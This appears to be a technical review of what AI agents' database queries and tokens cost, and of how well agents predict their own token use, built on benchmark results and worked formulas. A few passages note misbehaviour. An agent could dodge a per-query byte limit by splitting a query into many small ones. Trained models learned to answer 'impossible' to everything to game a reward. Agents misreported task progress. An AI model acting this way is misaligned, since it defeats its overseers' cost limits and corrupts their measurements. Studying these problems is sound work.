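An agent about to query a database can call the database's own cost estimator as a tool. It should use EXPLAIN, which only plans the query, rather than EXPLAIN ANALYZE, which runs the query to report actual row counts, using the resources the agent was trying to estimate. The agent should not read PostgreSQL's cost units as milliseconds or cents, but the harness could use a record of past queries to work out roughly how long a thousand units take on a particular machine. In BigQuery, the agent could do a dry run first and then set the limit on bytes slightly above the result.

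EXPLAIN can also help an agent estimate the price of reading a query's results. For PostgreSQL's example query of a whole table, the planner estimates a cost of only 445 units, but it also predicts 10,000 rows of 244 bytes each. Those 2.44 million bytes are about 610,000 tokens at four characters per token. Reading them once at Fable 5.2's input price would cost about $4.88, assuming they fit in the context. The version with a filter returns 100 rows, or about 6,100 tokens, which would cost about five cents. These figures are rough because numbers and dates take up different amounts of space on disk and as text, but they are accurate enough to show that the agent should add the filter.

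## What agents' queries cost the databases they use

An agent that adds a filter to a query saves its user the cost of reading the results and may save other people time. A company's teams usually share a data warehouse. If the marketing team's agent runs a heavy query, the data team may pay for it, and the finance team's reports may take longer.

Who bears the cost depends partly on how the company pays. Under BigQuery's on-demand pricing, each query adds to the bill according to how much data it reads. A company that has reserved capacity pays nothing extra for a heavy query, but its staff have fewer slots left for their own work. The amount of data a query reads can be a poor guide to the slot time it uses. In *Cost-Aware Text-to-SQL*, Deochake and Mukhopadhyay (2025) had six models write queries for BigQuery. Claude Sonnet 4.5's queries read less data on average than those of four of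 the other models, but one of its queries, a join of four tables, used 46,620 slot-seconds, enough to fill a reservation of 100 slots for almost eight minutes. Its other queries averaged about 72 slot-seconds.

Many small queries can also burden a database. Giurgiu and Nidd (2025), in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads*, argue that hundreds of agents looking up table and column names at once would compete for locks on the database's catalog, so some would have to wait for others to finish. They illustrate this with an imagined logistics company and give no measurements.

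### Exploring by trial and error

Unlike an analyst who has used a database for years, an agent has to find out which tables hold the data it needs, usually by sending trial queries. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) counted the queries that OpenAI's o3 model sent on 22 tasks, each of which required data from two separate databases and was run twice. The model sent an average of 12.67 queries per run. It used about 3.4 of these to look at tables and sample rows, 3.6 to examine particular columns, 4.3 to try out part of the final query, and 1.3 to attempt the whole query. About nine in ten queries were therefore preparation. About half the runs got the right answer.

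Much of this work is repetitive. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini made 50 independent attempts at each question in BIRD, a standard test of writing database queries. Liu and colleagues divided the query plans into their component operations, such as reading a table or joining two. Often fewer than 10% to 20% of these were distinct, so a database that recognized the repeats could skip much of the work. A single agent may repeat itself less than these separate attempts did. The extra queries were still useful, since success rates rose by 14% to 70% as the models made more of them.

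When the prompt included hints from a human expert, such as which column held the relevant information, o3's average fell from 12.67 queries to 10.38. Liu and colleagues propose that databases give agents such hints, along with information about cost. Before running an unexpectedly expensive query, the database would report the estimated cost and suggest a narrower query, perhaps covering California instead of the whole United States. It could also offer an approximate answer, or an answer it had just computed for another agent. The researchers didn't test the cost information, and the models in their experiments are now old.

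A common way to inspect a table is to request all its columns with LIMIT 5, which returns only five rows. In BigQuery, Google Cloud still bills this query for reading the entire table unless the table is clustered, meaning that related rows are stored together in blocks. The largest table in Deochake and Mukhopadhyay's test was 113 gigabytes. Looking at five full rows of an unclustered table that size would cost about 64 cents at $6.25 per TiB (about 1.1 trillion bytes). BigQuery's preview function returns rows free of charge, but an agent can use it only if the harness provides it as a tool.

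### The warehouse bill in Argo-Bench

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) recorded what agents spent on a large data warehouse. The warehouse held 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows for a simulated food delivery company in New York. The study gave 14 models 210 tasks, such as forecasting courier pay or banning fraudulent accounts. Most models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, producing 9,869 graded runs in total.

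Together, the agents scanned 986 TiB on BigQuery, equivalent to reading the whole 941-gigabyte warehouse about 1,150 times. At list price, the scans come to $6,160, compared with $14,502 in model fees, so a company that tracked only model fees would have missed 30% of the total cost.

The table shows seven of the models, each at the highest effort tested. A task counts as failed if it scored below 5 out of 100 and as solved if it scored at least 95. The last column is the model's total warehouse bill divided by the number of tasks it solved.

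| Model | Model fees per task | Warehouse cost per task | Share of warehouse cost on failed tasks | Warehouse cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.71 | $0.82 | 9% | $2.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.71 | $0.61 | 15% | $2.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.49 | $0.60 | 22% | $2.43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.42 | $1.31 | 47% | $7.42 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $4.89 | $1.63 | 57% | $11.77 |
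| GPT-6 Luna | $0.06 | $0.65 | 69% | $8.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.20 | $0.25 | 84% | $17.55 |

Opus 5.5 costs almost 80 times as much per task as Luna in model fees alone, but about eight times as much when warehouse costs are included. The warehouse accounts for more than 90% of the cost of a Luna run, so anyone who chose Luna for its low token price would have based the choice on the smaller part of the cost.

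The share of spending that goes to failed tasks is a poor measure of wastefulness, because a model that fails most tasks will have a high share even if its queries are efficient. Haiku has the highest share but the lowest warehouse cost per task. Muse Spark was more clearly wasteful, because it spent twice as much on the warehouse as Opus but solved only 14% of the tasks, compared with 35% for Opus.

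These agents' instructions didn't mention the cost of queries, none of their tools returned an estimate, and the warehouse bill didn't affect their score. Agents told to keep costs down might have spent less.

### Why a limit on each query doesn't limit the total

Tomitsuka and colleagues allowed each query to scan at most 20 GiB, which costs 20/1,024 × $6.25, or about 12 cents. They set no limit on the number of queries. The most an agent can spend in *n* queries is therefore

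*n* × $0.122,

which has no upper limit of its own. The most expensive run, by Muse Spark, cost $11.36. That is the price of about 93 queries at the maximum size, and enough to read the whole warehouse twice. A run could last 500 turns, so an agent that sent one full-sized query per turn would have spent $61.

An agent can also run up a large bill by sending many queries that each stay well below the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly sent queries of about 0.7 gigabytes, roughly 3% of the maximum, but it sent so many that its warehouse cost averaged 86 cents a task, slightly more than Opus's. If BigQuery rejects a query on a year of data because it would read 60 GiB, the agent may still be able to read the same amount by sending twelve queries that each cover one month and read 5 GiB.

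To limit an agent's total usage, the harness could do a dry run of each query, add the estimated bytes to what the agent's run had already used, and refuse any query that would exceed the run's allowance. BigQuery's daily quotas also limit total usage, but they cover everything a user or project does. If an agent uses an analyst's account and exhausts the user quota, the analyst can't run queries for the rest of the day either. Exhausting a project quota could lock out the whole team. Giving the agent a separate account, with a quota well below the project's, would avoid most of this problem.

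### Correct queries that cost too much

Tests of query writing have mostly measured whether the answer is right. But two queries can return the same rows and require very different amounts of work, for example because one joins a table it doesn't need. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) proposes measures that take this difference into account. "Text-to-Big SQL" is the paper's term for turning questions in everyday language into queries on very large datasets.

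Their first measure, VES\*, gives a query zero if it returns the wrong rows or omits a required column. Otherwise the score is

(required columns ÷ returned columns) × (time for a reference query ÷ total time),

and VES\* is the average over all the questions. The total time includes the model's reasoning and its use of other tools. Suppose the reference query takes 10 seconds, while the agent takes 40 seconds and returns four columns when the user needed two. The score is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A second measure, VCES, divides each score by the total cost in dollars before averaging. If this attempt cost five cents, it would count as 2.5.

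The third measure is the expected cost of one valid answer, or CVQ. It equals the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs $2 and half of attempts succeed, a valid answer costs $4 on average. This assumes that somebody notices every wrong answer and asks the agent to try again. Eizaguirre and colleagues acknowledge that a query that returns the wrong number of rows may go unnoticed. In that case the company pays for only one attempt, but it may act on a false result.

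Accuracy matters more as the data grows, because each failed attempt takes longer. In one of their tests, a query took 13.3 times as long on a hundred times as much data. Most of the time went to the agent's own work on small datasets and to the query on large ones. At the larger sizes, GPT-5.2 was more than twice as cost-effective as Gemini 3 Pro, which made more mistakes. The researchers stopped each agent after the first query it ran, so their figures leave out most of the trial and error that Liu and colleagues observed.

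Deochake and Mukhopadhyay show that correct queries can differ widely in how much data they read. Each of the six models they tested answered 30 questions about a 230-gigabyte copy of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help, and 179 of the 180 answers were right. But GPT-5.1's queries read 6.0 gigabytes on average, 3.4 times as much as Claude Opus 4.5's. The medians were much closer, between 1.2 and 1.6 gigabytes, so a few very large queries account for most of the gap. GPT-5.1's largest query read 36.6 gigabytes. For one correct answer, it requested every column in the table of questions, including the full text of each post.

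A query's running time and its obvious mistakes were both poor guides to its cost. Running time had a correlation of only 0.16 with bytes read, because BigQuery can read a lot of data quickly by spreading the work over many machines. Gemini 3 Pro left out a useful date filter in 9 of 18 queries and GPT-5.1 in only 3, yet Gemini's queries read less than half as much data on average. A dry run would have given the number of bytes directly.

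The three models that reasoned at length before answering read 44.5% less data than the other three. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay expect this saving to outweigh the cost of the extra reasoning, but they didn't count model fees. The saving was about 1.1 cents a query, enough for only about 210 output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's current price. On a warehouse a hundred times larger, the same percentage might save a dollar a query, which would make the extra reasoning easier to justify.

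### Whether agents would act on an estimate

A limited search found no study that gave agents an estimate of the data each query would scan and measured whether they then scanned less. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay deliberately left advice about cost out of their prompts and left testing an instruction such as "minimize bytes scanned" to future work.

*CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026) describes the closest work, a system that checks an agent's queries before they reach a Neo4j database, which stores records as a network of linked items. The system uses Neo4j's planner to estimate how many rows a query will produce and rejects the query if the estimate is too high. In one example, an agent requests every combination of actor and movie. The planner estimates 2.4 million rows, which is over the limit of 100,000, so the system rejects the query, identifies the operation responsible, and suggests specifying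 a relationship between the actors and the movies.

Tomczak tested whether models could repair 98 rejected queries, and the best method fixed 81% to 95% of them, depending on the model. But the queries had faulty syntax or used the wrong names. None had been rejected for resource use, so the test doesn't show whether a model would find a way to get the same answer with fewer resources.

The estimates were usually exact for simple queries, but for queries that filtered on a property, such as a movie's year, the median estimate was 39 times the true number of rows. With an error that large, the system would estimate 117,000 rows for a query that returns 3,000, and reject it. Byte counts from a BigQuery dry run are more dependable, but they leave out the load on slots. Pathak writes that warehouses' standard estimates often differ from the actual cost of running a query by a factor of ten or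 more.

Argo-Bench would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Researchers could give half the agents a dry-run estimate before each query and compare the total bytes scanned per run, since an agent might respond to a high estimate by splitting the query up. They would also need to compare scores, because an agent trying to save money might skip a costly query that is worth running. In one task, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol had to work out which customers were members of a discount program. It checked its first rule against 198,230 orders and found 1,057 from supposed members who had received no benefit. It then rebuilt the rule and was one of only three models to get the task right.

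## Asking an agent to predict its token use before it starts

An agent can use a BigQuery dry run to find out how many bytes a query will read. No tool gives a similar figure for the agent's own tokens, so the simplest approach is to ask the agent for an estimate. Bai and colleagues tested this with eight models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. The models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with tests that check each fix. Each model attempted every problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs to compare with the estimates.

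### Why the total is hard to foresee

Most of the tokens in these runs were reread text. In one run that Bai and colleagues followed call by call, the cost of rereading rose smoothly. The jumps in cost came from actions that brought in new text, such as opening a file or running tests, and an agent can't be sure beforehand when it will take those actions.

Predicting the bill is slightly different from predicting token use, because rereading doesn't always account for most of the bill. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the newer Kimi K3 on five problems from the same set. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because the cache supplied 96.3% of the input at a discount.

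The apparent difficulty of a problem is a weak guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Software engineers had estimated how long a person would need for each of the 500 problems, and Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with token use. They found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means that the problem rated harder used more tokens in every pair and 0 means that the ratings are no help. Without ties, 0.32 would mean the ratings put 66% of pairs in the right order. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

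The same agent also uses different numbers of tokens on the same problem. The longest of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. These runs were no more accurate than those with middling token use, so the extra tokens mostly went to repeated work.

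Failed attempts also use more tokens. There were 100 problems that no model solved and 230 that every model solved. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on an unsolved problem than on a solved one, while for GPT-5 the difference was under half a million. An agent that expects to succeed will therefore tend to underestimate its token use on problems it can't solve.

### The prediction test

Each agent kept its usual tools and could search the repository, read files and run the existing tests, but it had to finish with an estimate instead of attempting the fix. It had to estimate input and output tokens for each of seven stages, from copying the repository to the final clean-up. The prompt included a worked example in which an agent looks into a bug with version numbers and estimates 1,250,000 input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Bai and colleagues collected three estimates from each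 model for each problem.

The estimates were only loosely related to actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Most models predicted output better than input. Kimi K2 was the exception, with a correlation of 0.38 for input. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others on both.

All eight models underestimated their token use, especially for input tokens. Their input estimates stayed within a narrow range even when actual input reached millions of tokens. The worked example doesn't seem to have caused this. When the researchers removed it, only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still followed the instructions reliably. Those two then underestimated by even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

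The wording of the prompt may explain part of the error. It defined input as all the tokens sent to the model but didn't explain that the harness resends the whole history at every call. In the worked example, the reading stage has files totalling about 130,000 tokens and an estimate of 450,000, with no calculation shown. An agent that counts each file only once will estimate far too low, by a factor of 32 in the sixty-call run worked out earlier. Explaining the rereading in the prompt might reduce the error, but Bai and colleagues didn't try this.

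In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their token use from the task description, without access to the code. All six underestimated on average. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 1,801 tokens and used about 56,000. Its estimate is about the length of a single long reply, and the prompt didn't specify what kind of harness would run the task.

An agent's token use can depend heavily on its harness. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 used 4.37 million tokens in Fradkin and Krishnan's own simple harness and 321.3 million in Codex, where it had twice as much time per task. It solved 24 tasks in the simple harness and 35 in Codex. A single estimate based on the task description could not have been right for both.

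### Correlation and bias

Correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the true numbers. For estimates *e* and true numbers *t*, it is

*r* = Σ(*e* − mean *e*)(*t* − mean *t*) ÷ √[Σ(*e* − mean *e*)² × Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²].

Dividing every estimate by five divides both the numerator and denominator of *r* by five, so *r* stays the same. You therefore can't tell from the correlation that the estimates are too low, but you can from the bias, which is the average of *e* − *t*.

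Here are two invented agents that estimate the same four tasks.

| Task | True tokens | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 4 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Agent A's estimates have a correlation of 1 with its actual token use, but each estimate is only a fifth of the actual amount. Agent B's estimates have no bias, because they are right on average, but they are no higher for large tasks than for small ones.

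Agent A's fault is easy to repair. Once the harness has a few finished runs to compare with the estimates, it can multiply new estimates by five. Telling the model about its past errors is less dependable. Fradkin and Krishnan gave their models a summary of their record, including how far actual use typically exceeded their estimates. The median estimate rose only from 19% to 25% of actual use. (Their text also gives a starting figure of 2%, but that doesn't fit the averages they report for each model.)

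The models in Bai and colleagues' test had both faults. Their input estimates hardly grew with the size of the task, so no single multiplier would suit both small and large tasks. A more flexible correction would still be limited by the weak correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, even the best straight-line correction would reduce the error by only 8% compared with predicting the average for every task, since √(1 − 0.39²) = 0.92.

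### What such estimates are good for

Agent A would rank a user's jobs perfectly by token use. A correlation of 0.39 gives a poor ranking, though better than chance. If estimates and true numbers followed a bell-shaped distribution, an agent with this correlation would put about 63% of pairs of jobs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

Warnings can also work with biased estimates. Under the same assumption, if the harness flagged the tenth of jobs with the highest estimates, about 26% of the flagged jobs would be among the most expensive tenth, compared with 10% if it flagged jobs at random. Bai and colleagues suggest using estimates to warn users early or ask for their approval. About three in four of the warnings would be wrong, which might be acceptable if each one takes the user only a moment.

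The threshold for a warning has to allow for the bias. Suppose a user wants a warning before any job over two million tokens. Agent A estimates one million for task 4, so the user gets no warning, but the job uses five million. A threshold based on the agent's past estimates, such as the highest tenth of them, avoids this problem.

For quoting a price, Agent A's estimates would be useless unless somebody corrected them. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, a provider relying on them would quote $1 for task 4 and spend $5 on it. A hard cap at twice the estimate would be no better, because it would stop all four runs when they were 40% complete. Jiaxin Pei, one of Bai's co-authors, calls the inability to predict costs "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing", in which customers pay for finished work, according to Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*

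The problem persists in newer models. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents' estimates before a task began were about as accurate as those of statistical models trained on past runs. But the ranges the agents gave, which should have contained the true number 90% of the time, did so only 52.7% of the time.

### What it costs to make an estimate

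Exploring a repository before giving an estimate also uses tokens. In Bai and colleagues' test, making an estimate cost less than 6% as much as doing the task for GPT-5.2, and 32% as much for Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task, and their estimates still weren't the best.

If Sonnet 4.5 estimates every job first, the total bill rises by 32%, so the estimates cover their cost only if they lead the user to cancel jobs that would have made up at least 32% of the original bill. For GPT-5.2 the figure is about 6%. For the two older models, even canceling every job wouldn't save enough to cover the estimates.

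If the user approves the job, though, the agent could continue in the same context and use what it read while exploring. Bai and colleagues kept predictions and attempts separate, so their figures don't include this saving. A harness could also skip the prediction for small jobs, but it would need another way to recognize them.

### What an agent knows about itself

Bai and colleagues argue that the agent doing the work has privileged access to what drives its token use, including the repository it would explore, the tools it would call and how deeply it would plan. But another program given the same repository and list of tools could inspect them too. Only the agent's own habits, such as how many files it tends to open or how often it rechecks a fix, could be private to it.

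It isn't clear where an agent would get information about these habits. Unless the harness provides a record, the model can't look up how long its previous runs took. It may not have access to its own settings either. In Smékal's test, raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the problem. The person who chose the setting would be better able to predict that increase.

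*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a suitable test, in which a model must report on its own state better than another model with the same outside information. Researchers could have Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 inspect the same repository and predict both their own token use and each other's. Bai and colleagues asked each model only about itself, so their results can't show whether a model predicts its own token use better than another model would.

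Tests on other kinds of behavior give mixed results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, and found no advantage for models predicting their own behavior. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with their behavior, compared with 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general". When the models instead saw a record of their own past behavior, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record.

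*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result by training two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other learned to predict its own. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behavior more than explanations written by other models did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models predict themselves better, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing.

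None of these studies measured token use. An advantage in explaining one answer might not carry over to a run of fifty calls, where token use depends heavily on what the tools return. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), for example, one agent read 1.8 million input tokens, at least a hundred times the normal amount, because its tools returned enormous lines of machine-generated code. The agent couldn't have predicted this from self-knowledge, but it might have by checking the file sizes.

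### What no predictor could know

Because repeated runs differ, even a perfect knowledge of the task and the agent would leave some error. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* measured how much by having three models each review and fix 27 proposed code changes three times. The researchers divided the variation in token use, measured on a logarithmic scale, into differences between code changes and differences between runs on the same change. The reliability of a single run is

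variation between changes ÷ (variation between changes + variation between runs).

The reliability was 0.713 ÷ (0.713 + 0.313), or about 0.70, for Qwen3.6, 0.95 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5. The highest correlation any forecast could reach is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and above 0.97 for the other two. These limits may be unusually high because the changes ranged from 1 to 5,474 lines. If the jobs were more alike, random differences would make up more of the variation.

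Smékal measured the variation between runs on bug fixes by running Kimi K3 fifteen times with each combination of problem, prompt and reasoning effort. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34. If a job typically costs $3 and the costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs will cost between $2.24 and $4.02, and about 95% between $1.67 and $5.39. Even a perfect predictor could not predict beforehand where in that range the next run will fall, so it would have to give a range for a single run.

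This variation alone probably doesn't explain correlations as low as 0.39. Smékal also tried to predict the cost of a new problem from four others, which gave a correlation of only 0.08 with the cost of individual runs. After one trial run on the new problem, with low reasoning effort, the correlation rose to 0.72. A forecaster could therefore use the trial to learn something about the problem that holds across runs. Smékal tested only five problems and one model, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

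The trial run cost 11 cents, about a fifth of the average run at maximum effort. That is a smaller share than Sonnet 4.5 used for its estimates, and the trial also produced an attempted fix. Kimi K3 solved four of the five problems in at least 98% of runs across all effort levels, so the trial would usually have solved those problems.

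## Revising the estimate during the work, and training a model to do it

A trial run gives an agent some evidence, and the real attempt provides more. After ten steps of fixing a bug, the agent has seen how long the files are, whether its first idea worked and how many tokens it has used, so its estimate should be better than it was at the start. Lin and colleagues tested whether agents' estimates improve as they work, and whether training helps.

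### Replaying a recorded run

The agent first works through a task without giving estimates, while the harness records each turn, the resources it used and the final result. Lin and colleagues describe these runs as free of budget constraints, although their appendix lists token limits for two of the tasks. They then give the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, with a summary of the resources used so far. The model must estimate how much more the run will use, as a lower and an upper bound, or answer "impossible" if it predicts that the run can no longer succeed within its limit. The researchers repeat the question with the record up to each later turn except the last, when nothing remains to predict.

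The model's answers don't become part of the run. If the agent had given estimates while it worked, the tokens used for estimating would have added to the total it was trying to predict. The researchers left live estimates to future work.

### Scoring a range

For a run that succeeded, the score of an estimate is

coverage × tightness.

Coverage is 1 if the range contains the true remaining cost *R*, and 0 if it doesn't. For a range from *L* to *H*, tightness is

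1 − (*H* − *L*) ÷ *R*,

or 0 if that number is negative. An answer of "impossible" also scores 0 when the run succeeded.

Suppose a run will use another 1,000 tokens and the agent answers "900 to 1,200". The range contains 1,000, so coverage is 1. It is 300 tokens wide, so tightness is 0.7 and the score is 0.7. An answer of "1,050 to 1,150" scores 0, although it misses by only 50 tokens. An answer of "400 to 1,600" also scores 0, because its width of 1,200 tokens is more than the 1,000 the run will use.

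This rule favors narrow ranges so strongly that a cautious agent would score badly. With the spread that Smékal measured between repeated runs, 90% of runs of a typical $3 job cost between $1.85 and $4.86. That range is $3 wide, so it scores zero whenever the job costs $3 or less, and it averages only about 0.08. A range from $2.41 to $3.74 contains the true cost just 55% of the time but averages about 0.30, which is close to the best possible. The instructions asked the models for the tightest range that still covered the true cost, without naming a level of coverage. Low coverage is therefore weaker evidence against the models here than in the test by Ouyang and colleagues, who asked for 90%.

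### The four tasks

In Sokoban, a puzzle on an 8×8 grid, the agent has to push two boxes onto their targets within 2,500 tokens. It can't pull a box, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Search-R1, the agent has 3,500 tokens to answer a question that draws on several documents, and at each turn it either searches once or answers. On SWE-bench, it has up to 160 turns to fix each problem.

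In the fourth task, the simulated warehouse, the agent runs a manufacturing firm that supplies five retailers. Demand is based on 22 weeks of a real electronics distributor's sales. The agent starts with $500,000, an empty warehouse and a $200,000 credit line. Every two weeks it decides what to produce, how to ship it and whether to borrow. Production takes 25 to 45 days, shipping takes about 32 days by sea or 6 by air, and the retailers pay after 30 days. The agent has to estimate its remaining spending in dollars, time in weeks and storage in item-weeks. Storing 1,000 items for six weeks uses 6,000 item-weeks.

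More cash is always better in the warehouse, so no run simply succeeds or fails. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each recorded run a target for final cash and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs met them. In the runs that did, the limits on spending and storage were at most 20% above what the run used. For one of these runs, a spending limit of $1.2 million meant that the run had cost between $1 million and $1.2 million, a hint that an agent wouldn't have in real use.

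### How the untrained agents did

The researchers tested five models, with reasoning switched off or set low. The table gives the share of estimated ranges on successful runs that contained the true remaining cost.

| Model | Software repair | Search | Puzzle | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
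| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Models that were better at a task weren't much better at estimating it. Opus solved the most software problems, but GPT-5.2's ranges were right more often. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and estimation skill, though they attach the same figure to more than one pair of measures. For the 15 model and task combinations with a success rate, the published results give a correlation of 0.44 between success and the percentages in the table. Almost all of that comes from Qwen, which had the lowest success rate on every task, and the correlation among the other four models is −0.06.

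In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were more often too low than too high, and weaker models tended to underestimate more. Bai and colleagues found the same bias in estimates made before the work began, so information from part of the run doesn't remove it.

The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget (1,500 of 2,500 tokens in the puzzle). "Impossible" became a common answer only in the last fifth of the run. In the search task, four of the five models almost never detected a failing run, perhaps because most of their runs lasted only two to four turns.

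The estimates changed during a run but didn't always improve. Lin and colleagues scored how well each model told feasible runs from impossible ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini's score on the puzzle was 40.0 for its first estimates alone and 61.9 for all its estimates together. Qwen's corresponding scores on software repair were 47.6 and 35.1. Harness designers therefore can't assume that the latest estimate is the most reliable.

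Newer models may instead report that a finished task is still under way. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents in a simulated telecom help desk end each message by naming the task's stage as gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in only 6% to 12% of messages sent partway through the work, but in 87% to 89% of those sent after it was finished. GPT-6 Astra was right every time partway through, once the researchers had removed some extra formatting from its replies, but only 48% of the time after finishing. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. When any of these three models was wrong about a finished task, it always named an earlier stage.

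Wang and colleagues didn't ask about cost, but an agent that mistakes a finished job for an unfinished one will presumably overestimate the remaining cost. Some of the mistakes may be due to wording, because in certain tasks the right ending was to hand the customer over to a person, and an agent could reasonably not count that as "finished".

### Comparison with a straight line

A harness can also estimate the remaining cost without asking the agent, by assuming that spending will continue at the same rate:

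remaining cost = (cost so far ÷ turns so far) × total turns − cost so far.

If the warehouse agent has spent $300,000 in four of eleven turns, the formula gives $75,000 × 11 − $300,000 = $525,000. Lin and colleagues compared the formula with the midpoint of each agent's range. The results were mixed for spending, where the formula often did as well as the agents. The agents were usually closer for storage, especially early in the run.

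The difference probably comes from the empty warehouse. The fastest goods take about two turns to arrive, so after one turn the firm has stored nothing, and the formula predicts that it never will. The agent can see its orders in the record and work out that stock is on the way. Its estimates are most useful when the record contains evidence that the future will differ from the past.

The formula also needs the total number of turns, which is fixed in the warehouse but unknown for a bug fix.

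### Training on recorded runs

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters, in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to imitate example answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The examples came from recorded runs of an easier puzzle, with one box on a six-by-six grid. Because the runs were already over, the researchers knew how many tokens remained at every point and could write the correct answer to each question, either "impossible" or a range centered on the true number. They trained the model on 794 examples and tested it on 380 others, half of them feasible.

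Fine-tuning alone raised the accuracy of the model's feasible-or-impossible judgments from 25.5% to about 90%. A model that always answered "impossible" would have scored 50%, so the low starting figure exaggerates the gain. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the form of the answer.

Accurate ranges were harder to teach, and the results depended on how wide the example ranges were. In the table, "±10%" means the example ranges ran from 10% below the true number to 10% above it. The error is the typical distance from the middle of the model's range to the true number, as a share of the true number.

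| Width of the example ranges | Coverage | Median error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 26% | 45% | 0.277 |
| ±30% | 37% | 54% | 0.210 |
| ±100 tokens | 47% | 49% | 0.105 |
| ±500 tokens | 85% | 68% | 0.087 |
| ±1,000 tokens | 90% | 170% | 0.087 |
| ±10%, then reinforcement learning | 28% | 39% | 0.289 |
| ±30%, then reinforcement learning | 47% | 28% | 0.264 |

Training examples with wide ranges taught the model to give ranges that were usually right but uninformative. If 400 tokens remain, the range in the ±1,000 example runs from 1 to 1,400. The reward was 0.2 for a correct "impossible" and up to 1.8 for a range, depending on how narrow it was. In the two rows with the widest ranges, correct "impossible" answers account for the whole average reward of 0.087, so the ranges added almost no reward.

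Reinforcement learning helped the ±30% model most, raising its coverage from 37% to 47% and cutting its median error from 54% to 28%. Lin and colleagues describe coverage as capping at 47% after both kinds of training, but this is roughly the coverage the model reached with ranges narrow enough to be useful. Training on wide examples alone raised coverage to 90%. The model with the highest reward had only 28% coverage, as expected from a rule that favors narrow ranges. Reinforcement learning reduced coverage from 53% to 13% in a ±100 model that had been through fewer rounds of fine-tuning.

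Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed in all three attempts. In two, the model learned to answer "impossible" to every question, which raises the average reward from the untrained model's 0.021 to 0.1, because that answer earns 0.2 on half the questions. To do better, the model needed ranges that were both narrow and correct, but it rarely produced these by chance, so training had few to reinforce. In the third attempt, the model gave single numbers instead of ranges.

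The same two-stage training had mixed results on other tasks. Coverage reached 57% for search and 79% for spending in the warehouse task, although the warehouse model may have learned to use the hint in the limits. On software repair, the most realistic task, coverage was zero, and only about half the answers were in the right format.

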